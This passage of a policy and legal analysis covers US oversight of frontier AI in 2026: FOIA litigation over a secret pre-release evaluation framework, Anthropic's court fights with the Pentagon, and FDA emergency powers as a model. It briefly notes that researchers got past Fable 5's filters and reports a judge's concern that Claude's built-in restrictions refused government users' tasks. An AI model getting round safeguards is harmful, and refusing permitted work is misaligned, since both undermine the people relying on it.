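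Members of both parties objected to how BIS was using its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the agency was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

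These objections carried some weight because BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. A committee that controls an agency's powers or money can impose consequences as well as ask questions, and Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences be possible. But the hearing did not produce the evaluation behind the June order or a threshold for the next one.

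Congress's own researchers, the Congressional Research Service, also had to work from the public text. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the service told members that the executive order did not define a covered frontier model and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work. It warned that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if developers stayed out, officials defined the category too narrowly or the review was too short. It also noted that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so some of the secrecy predates the framework.

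Several senators also asked the administration in writing for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

Congress can also find out through the Government Accountability Office or the Commerce Department's inspector general. Both can examine classified records and publish their conclusions without the secret details. An auditor could check whether officials had written down any threshold before 12 June, and whether they had applied it to more than one company. This would answer the members' most important question without revealing the test to attackers.

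### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency does not release them. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit concerned with threats to democratic institutions, asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for it. It sent the request to the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI, and to BIS and the Treasury. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

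Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies to list anything they withheld and justify each decision. Lawyers call this list a *Vaughn index*, after a 1973 court case. The index lets the requester and a judge examine the reasons for secrecy without seeing the documents.

Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September (No. 26-3064). It asked the judge to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and release the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026). It argued that the information would be out of date within weeks, because officials would apply the framework again each time a company released a powerful model.

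Congress also faced a 30 September deadline to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives legal protection to companies that share information about software flaws. In July the administration had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share such information. An official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Protect Democracy thought members of Congress should see how the programme worked before they voted to extend the protection.

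The first release came quickly, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes its 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy as almost entirely blanked out. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to release the key documents despite an agreement reached that month. Such agreements usually define what an agency will search for, and the agency may still be free to withhold what it finds.

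The refusal came on 30 October in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered for all four agencies. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the government had found and withheld in full:

| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
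|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, protection under another statute, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, protection under another statute, confidential business information |

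The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what a White House official implied on 3 August, that the framework was unclassified. The official may have misspoken, or the government may have classified the text later, as its rules allow in limited circumstances, and the government could easily explain either.

The government also told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part of the records for release. That claim implies that no sentence of the seven-page framework is safe to publish. Yet the White House had discussed the document at a meeting with a group of companies, including some that compete with each other. Those companies may have promised confidentiality, so the meeting does not prove that publication would be harmless, but it does make withholding the whole document harder to justify than redacting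 parts of it.

The claim of privilege is stronger in some respects. The exemption protects advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, so it normally gives a finished policy little protection. But the government also relied on the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told the Daily Signal that the agencies implementing it have no executive privilege. A court may have to decide whether the framework is advice to the president or a policy that agencies are using.

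The government claimed that the records were protected under another statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Protect Democracy had wanted the records partly so that Congress could make an informed decision about renewing that Act.

Even without the documents, the index shows that the emails and letters on trusted partners begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and more than a month before the date on the framework. So officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished the framework meant to govern those decisions. The records continue until 17 September, well after GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had become generally available, which suggests that the practice did not end with those two models.

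According to the index, the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had sent to the national cyber director. This matches OpenAI's account that it shared names and the government gave feedback. It also supports the claim that officials granted early access, although the White House's July denial was about general release.

The government offered the draft executive order as its only record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If its search was thorough, these agencies may have no separate document explaining which law supports either programme. The government needs little legal authority to ask a company for help, so this would matter less if both programmes are truly voluntary, but it would matter a great deal if officials were using the framework to decide which products could go on sale.

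By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the government to release some or all of them, though judges often defer to officials on national security.

### Who does the government's testing centre answer to?

CAISI tested Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6, and is now the main source of official evidence about frontier models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

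On 8 November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), also described concerns about the centre's independence.

The centre belongs to the department that issued the June order, so it was never fully independent and could not have served as the outside reviewer that the five tests require. Its findings were still useful because technical staff could, at least in principle, tell political officials that a model was safer or more dangerous than they had assumed.

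An informal line to the White House could make that harder. If officials there want a favoured company's model released, or a rival's delayed, they could pressure testers before anyone writes down a result. The White House also has ordinary reasons to want early results, since the national cyber director helps run the framework and may need to warn other agencies about a dangerous model. Which explanation is closer to the truth depends on whether officials can change the findings or only receive them.

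Informal reporting also leaves fewer records for an auditor or a court to examine later. Public access to those records may also depend on which White House office receives the reports. Protect Democracy's lawsuit treats the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as agencies covered by the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act does not cover the president's closest advisers. If the testers report to those advisers, the public may have no right to request the advisers' records of what the testers told them.

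## What can courts do after an emergency order?

Members of Congress and journalists can press the government to explain an emergency order, but a judge can set it aside if there is a legal ground for doing so. In most disputes with agencies that ground is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but export law excludes it, so anyone challenging an order like the one of 12 June has to rely on the Constitution or show that the department exceeded its authority under the statute. Two courts considered such constitutional arguments in 2026, when Anthropic sued over a different restriction, and they reached opposite results within a month.

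### How much warning does the Constitution require?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and companies have this protection too. It usually entitles them to notice and a chance to answer before the government acts, which lawyers call *pre-deprivation process*. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court gave three factors for deciding how much process is due:

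- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the procedure the government used, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. He lost his case because he had been able to respond in writing beforehand and could get a full hearing and back payments later. Judges don't assign numbers to the three factors, but they make much the same comparison as an official who weighs the harm from a two-day delay against the harm from a mistaken shutdown.

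The government can act without warning in an emergency if it can show why a warning would have defeated the purpose. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court accepted that the Treasury could freeze, without advance notice, the assets of a charity it suspected of supporting terrorism, since the charity could have moved the money. But the emergency excused only the lack of advance notice. The court held that the Treasury had violated due process because it told the charity just one of its three reasons for investigating, and did not offer an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The charity still lost on that point, because the judges thought a fair procedure would have produced the same result.

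Two years later, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, decided *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which involved no such emergency. Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. On the advice of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president decided. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, but the court held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure as unfair.

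On 18 August 2026 the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what Hesai was owed. The government must notify the organisation first, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on and allow at least a written reply, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Hesai's victory was limited because the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing.

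These requirements are modest. An official could email a two-page summary in the morning and read the company's answer the next day.

### The four-page memorandum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. Officials wanted access to the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not allow their use in lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

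The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth made the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Judge Rita Lin, who decided Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco on 27 August, found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, completed the memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement.

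Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But according to evidence that the government did not dispute, Anthropic supplies a finished model and cannot then alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the model before anyone uses it, and it stays the same until the Pentagon approves a replacement.

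Anthropic could have explained this in a letter if the Pentagon had asked, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Michael repeated his warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it installs new versions, so it had plenty of time to hear from the company first.

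Other evidence counted against an emergency. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Secrecy did not impede the court's review, since the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket.

### Which claims won and which failed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On the First Amendment claim, she found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements about AI safety. Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government could not show that it would have taken the same steps if the company had refused the contract terms quietly.

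On due process, Lin found that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to be considered for government work. Courts call this combination *stigma-plus* and treat it as a loss of liberty. The government therefore owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before making the designation.

The APA claims gave Lin the most to examine. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which she read as covering hidden acts rather than open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also ignored some of the law's safeguards:

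- He asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- His notices to Congress left out the required discussion of alternatives.
- The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, whom the Pentagon's own regulations specify.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

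Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin held that the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She also rejected claims against bodies that had taken no part, such as the Social Security Administration. She rejected one APA claim against five other bodies, including the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

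Lin decided that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to an injunction, a court order against enforcing the measures. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer has a point about the uncertainty, but the Pentagon could have avoided it by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

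Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed a preliminary injunction that Judge Lin granted in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in a related case.

### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that decision directly in the D.C. Circuit. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael insisted Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The second exclusion probably explains why he could say this.

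On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026).

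The judges disagreed partly because they considered different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after handing it over. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, emphasised the restrictions that the company builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Claude can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening, so correcting Michael's misunderstanding would not have removed this concern.

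The rulings are harder to reconcile on procedure. The Pentagon's exclusion took effect immediately on 4 March, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit on 4 June that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin had held that, without an emergency, a chance to object afterwards was not enough. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict and contrasted the military's needs with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

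Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court decides, it remains uncertain how much notice the government owes an American AI company.

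### What is left against an export-control order

Both Pentagon cases concerned procurement laws, which Hegseth used to decide whose products the military and its contractors could use. Lutnick's June order instead used export controls to restrict whom Anthropic could serve. The claims that succeeded in San Francisco would therefore have had mixed prospects against it.

| Claim | Result before Judge Lin | Prospects against the June order |
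|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won | Available, but the letter did not mention Anthropic's speech |
| No notice or hearing | Won | Available if a court finds a protected interest, though the government has a better claim of urgency |
| Arbitrary or unlawful action under the APA | Won | ECRA excludes it |
| Action beyond the government's powers, apart from the APA | Lost | Available, but only for an extreme error |

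The last of these claims is called *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". Courts may hear it even when Congress has excluded ordinary review, but they rarely uphold it. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and defies a specific prohibition in a statute.

The D.C. Circuit has considered such a claim under ECRA. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department had no power to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The court refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown an extreme enough error.

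The *ultra vires* standard is a serious problem for anyone challenging the June order, even someone with a good argument that section 4817 did not yet cover these models. A judge reviewing the order under the APA could adopt the better reading of the statute. In an *ultra vires* case, the same judge might prefer the challenger's reading and still rule for the government because the government's reading was arguable.

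Due process claims don't have to meet that test. ECRA's exclusion covers parts of the APA and does not mention the Constitution. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit heard a due process claim under a statute that restricted review more directly. But the challenger must first have a protected interest, and the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic would have done better to rely on its business inside the United States, where the order kept it from serving foreign residents and kept its own foreign staff from using the models. Its stigma-plus argument would have been weaker than in the Pentagon case, because Lutnick warned that foreign spies might use the models but did not call the company an adversary.

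The government could also have made a stronger case for urgency than Hegseth did. Researchers had already found a way past Fable 5's filters, and a public warning might have tipped off attackers. This could justify switching off the model on 12 June, and perhaps the short deadline. It does not explain why Anthropic was still waiting for written evidence once its staff were meeting officials at the Commerce Department. Under the reasoning in *Al Haramain*, a judge could have ordered the department to supply an unclassified summary while the models stayed offline.

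### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension can't catch up.

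According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that presidents use for sanctions. The APA claim has to overcome ECRA's exclusion of such claims. The sanctions law may not help Legion, since Lutnick relied on ECRA and the export regulations. The remaining claim, that he exceeded ECRA, must meet a demanding test.

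A customer would also struggle with a due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval, even though many would have to move. The government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. Legion's position is similar, because Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic, and Anthropic itself switched the models off for everyone.

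Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so there is no order left for a judge to vacate or suspend. If Legion is still pursuing the case, it has to show that the dispute is not *moot*. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a government can sometimes end a lawsuit by lifting the measure that caused it.

One exception covers *voluntary cessation*, when a defendant stops the conduct during a lawsuit. The defendant must then show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again. Lin applied this rule to the Pentagon, which still defended its actions and would not agree to an injunction. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it currently had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did similar things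 again.

*Fikre* could have helped Anthropic, because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change", an even weaker assurance than the FBI's. The government would reply that it lifted the order because Anthropic had accepted new commitments, and that any later order would depend on new facts and probably concern a new model. Legion has a harder case than Anthropic because it must show that a future order would probably affect its own work.

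Another exception covers acts that are *capable of repetition, yet evading review*. The act must end too soon for a court to decide the case first, and the same party must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated contracts lasting less than two years as short enough, so an 18-day order easily meets the first requirement.

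It is less clear whether officials are likely to use this power again. They showed in June that they were willing to, and Kessler later reminded companies that officials had the power. But no other developer is publicly known to have received a similar letter. The longer that remains true, the more the loss of another Legion model looks like a mere possibility.

### Could a model be speech?

A developer could avoid some of these problems by arguing that an export order restricts speech. The Constitution would then protect the developer even without the APA, and the government might have to follow a much stricter procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a Baltimore exhibitor who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled that censors must go to court and prove their case, that any restraint before then must be brief, and that the court must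 decide promptly. Lutnick's order had no end date and put the burden on Anthropic to apply for a licence.

*Freedman* applies to systems that restrict speech because of its content. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that content-neutral permit rules, such as those for park use, do not need the same safeguards. The government could argue that it was controlling a tool that can break into computers, regardless of the ideas in the tool's answers.

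The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an earlier dispute over export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and the government said he needed a licence to publish its source code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint because they lacked the safeguards *Freedman* required.

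The ruling never became binding law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules on encryption, and Bernstein's lawsuit ended without a final answer. However, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code has First Amendment protection.

Protecting a model's weights as speech would go further than protecting source code. The *Bernstein* panel relied on the fact that programmers can read source code, and did not decide whether object code, which computers run, is also speech. Weights are closer to object code, since a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his program.

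The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* instead compares Claude's answers to media curated by human editors, because developers choose the training data and give the model "editorial directions". The comparison is more convincing for deliberate choices, such as having a model refuse to help with surveillance, than for answers that no developer chose or foresaw. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

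Even if the answers are speech, the government could probably restrict working attack code more easily than a discussion of French grammar. The June order covered both, so its breadth would be one of the better arguments for a customer who wanted to keep reading ordinary answers.

Lin protected Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety but did not decide its other free speech theories or whether a model is speech. A developer could use her reasoning against an export order without claiming that its model is speech, but it would need evidence that officials were punishing it for its views. In the Pentagon case, Trump and Hegseth supplied that evidence in their posts. The officials who complained in June of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" were much less explicit.

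### Lost money and official goodwill

Winning in court would probably not have recovered the money the June order cost. When Lin found the Pentagon's designation unlawful, she could set it aside and prevent its enforcement, but she did not compensate Anthropic for its lost sales. Suing the federal government for damages requires Congress's permission, and the APA permits only suits for other remedies. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for damages, but not claims over an official's policy judgement, even if the official abused their discretion.

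A company could instead argue that the government had taken its property for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation". Courts have been unsympathetic to such claims when the government disrupts a contract for security reasons. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so the buyer received no compensation. Legion would face the same objection to its own claim.

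Takings claims over export restrictions have also failed. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost their jobs in Libya because of US sanctions, and the appeals court that hears most claims for compensation from the government found no taking. Anthropic could argue that its case is different because it also lost the use of its own products inside the United States. But it kept the models and could use them again after 18 days, and courts are reluctant to find a taking when a restriction is temporary. A restaurant owner in England has a much better chance of compensation for a mistaken closure because Parliament provided for it in advance.

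Anthropic also had a practical reason to negotiate. Lin granted her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which is fast for a federal court. If the company had sued over the June order on the first working day after it arrived, and a judge had moved as fast, an injunction would have come on 2 July, a day after Fable 5 returned.

A company that sues also risks antagonising a government it depends on for licences, tests and approved partners. The day after Legion sued, Anthropic did not endorse the case. It said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. Anthropic may have thought the talks were going well, but it had little reason to say anything else while it hoped to persuade Lutnick to restore its products.

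Suing does not always end cooperation. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March, and on 17 April senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. But the Pentagon had already broken with the company by then, and Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars, so it had less goodwill to protect than in June, when it still had a deal to lose. Customers are freer to sue because they usually need less from officials, but they also have weaker legal claims.

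## How does drug regulation combine emergency action with published standards?

In October 1937 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a labelling rule to take a poisonous medicine off sale, because federal law did not yet require medicines to be safe. Doctors had been treating streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets or powder. To sell the drug as a liquid, the S. E. Massengill company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

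The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. FDA headquarters learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the elixir. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed the sale of toxic drugs, so the FDA could not act on the danger. It instead made 25 seizures for misbranding, because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have brought a charge. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained of having to rely on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

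Campbell had used a power that Congress designed for another purpose, much as Lutnick did in June 2026 when he applied export controls to two AI models. But the evidence was much clearer in 1937, because the American Medical Association's laboratory had identified the poison and inspectors had confirmed deaths. Campbell also said publicly that his legal ground did not match the danger, and asked Congress for one that did.

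Congress responded to the disaster in about eight months. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, and companies then had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The disaster made the law urgent, but the drafting was already largely done. The bill had spent five years in Congress, according to FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, and Ballentine writes that legislators had settled most of their arguments over it by 1937.

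### From the first human trial to the pharmacy

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory results, details of the drug's chemistry and a plan for the trial. Under the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs*, the company can begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency objects. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the usual phases, in which Phase I tests for basic toxicity in healthy people and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients.

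The company then applies for approval to sell the drug. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless they agree on a longer period. The statute's grounds for refusal include inadequate safety tests, results that do not show the drug is safe, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means well-controlled trials by qualified experts. The company has to supply the evidence, so the Secretary can refuse approval just because there is too little information. A company that is refused approval has 60 days to appeal to a federal court.

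Congress also gave companies a way to find out what evidence would satisfy the FDA. A company can ask for a meeting to agree on the design and size of its main trials, and the agency must put any agreement in writing. Once testing begins, the agency cannot change the terms unless the company consents or a senior reviewer identifies a new scientific issue essential to judging the drug. A company can therefore learn how the general legal test applies to its product before paying for a large trial.

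Oversight continues after approval. The FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can require further trials or new warnings on the label.

### Stopping a trial by telephone

A *clinical hold* is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. An official can impose it by telephone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lists the grounds, which for an early trial include:

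- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the people in the trial;
- investigators without the right training or experience;
- misleading or incomplete information for those investigators;
- too little information to assess the risks.

The FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company before it imposes a hold on a trial, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It must briefly explain the hold when it imposes it, and send a written explanation within 30 days. If the company asks the agency to lift the hold and addresses every issue, the FDA must reply in writing, with reasons, within 30 days. The trial stays suspended if the agency misses that deadline.

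These rules developed in stages. When the FDA wrote clinical holds into its regulations in 1987, it had to respond to public comments. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that some commenters supported the holds while others objected to the proposed grounds and procedures. Ten years later Congress put several of the procedures into the statute, including the duty to reply in writing, as the FDA explained when it updated its rules. An agency can therefore start with imperfect emergency rules and improve them if outsiders can read and criticise them.

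### Phenformin and the imminent-hazard power

The Secretary must normally give a company notice and a chance to be heard before withdrawing approval of its drug. If the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary can suspend the approval immediately, but must then promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this decision, so a single senior official is accountable for it.

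The power had never been used before 1977, when the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* sets out the main events:

- On 22 April a consumer organisation asked the Secretary to suspend the drug.
- On 13 May the FDA held a public hearing, where the manufacturers and several doctors who later sued gave their views.
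- On 25 July the Secretary suspended approval and ordered general sales to end within 90 days.
- On 21 October, two days before that deadline, Corcoran refused to block the suspension.

The Secretary weighed the harm that phenformin was likely to cause during the ordinary withdrawal procedure against the risk to patients of losing it suddenly. He also considered whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal, and whether anything else could protect the public. FDA staff estimated that the drug would kill between four and 60 people a month. The ordinary procedure could take six to 12 months, and the Secretary estimated that between 10 and 700 people could die in that time. He stated this very wide range in his order, so his opponents could challenge it.

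Seven doctors and six patients sued. They argued that the hazard could not be imminent because much of the evidence was old, and that warnings on the label might be enough. Corcoran answered that a hazard can be imminent without being a crisis, as long as serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure can finish. He added that disagreement among experts did not make the decision arbitrary, and that the statute allowed the Secretary to suspend first and hold the hearing later. But he refused to rule for the government without a trial, because important facts were still in dispute.

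This definition of an emergency would be useful for AI because a reviewer could ask how much harm a model was likely to do before an ordinary hearing or rulemaking ended. But the slower an agency's ordinary procedure is, the more dangers count as imminent, so an agency that takes four years to write a rule could justify emergency action against almost anything. A legislature could reduce this problem by also setting a deadline for the ordinary procedure.

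The Secretary also limited the harm from a sudden withdrawal. Patients had up to 90 days to change treatment, and the few for whom phenformin's benefits outweighed its risks could still get it through a separate scheme. The doctors and patients called both arrangements unlawful, but Corcoran found them "eminently reasonable". His ruling shows that an official with the power to stop something immediately can also be allowed to phase it out.

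### Clinical holds and suspensions under the five tests

| Test | Clinical hold | Imminent-hazard suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Public standard | Yes, a list of grounds | Yes, but a general one |
| Reasons | Brief explanation at once, written explanation within 30 days | The order must state the Secretary's findings |
| Time limit | None on the hold, but the FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response | None, but the company can have an expedited hearing |
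| Independent review | The regulation offers only reconsideration within the FDA | A court can review the decision, as in the phenformin case |
| Remedy for error | The FDA can lift the hold | The Secretary must restore approval if the facts require it |

Both powers do much better than the June order at providing standards and reasons. But neither has an expiry date, and neither text provides compensation for a mistake, so an English restaurant owner has better protection in both respects. The 30-day reply partly makes up for this, because the FDA cannot ignore a company's answer.

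### Voluntary withdrawals, private holds and slow removals

The FDA rarely needs its strongest power because companies usually withdraw dangerous drugs when it asks. FDA's *CDER 2007 Update* called voluntary recall more efficient than going to court or seizing a product, and acknowledged that the agency had statutory authority to recall medical devices and biologics, such as vaccines, but not ordinary drugs. Companies recalled 851 prescription drugs that fiscal year. RAPS's *How Often Does FDA Withdraw Drugs* relays an estimate that the agency has withdrawn only around 600 applications over safety or effectiveness in its entire history.

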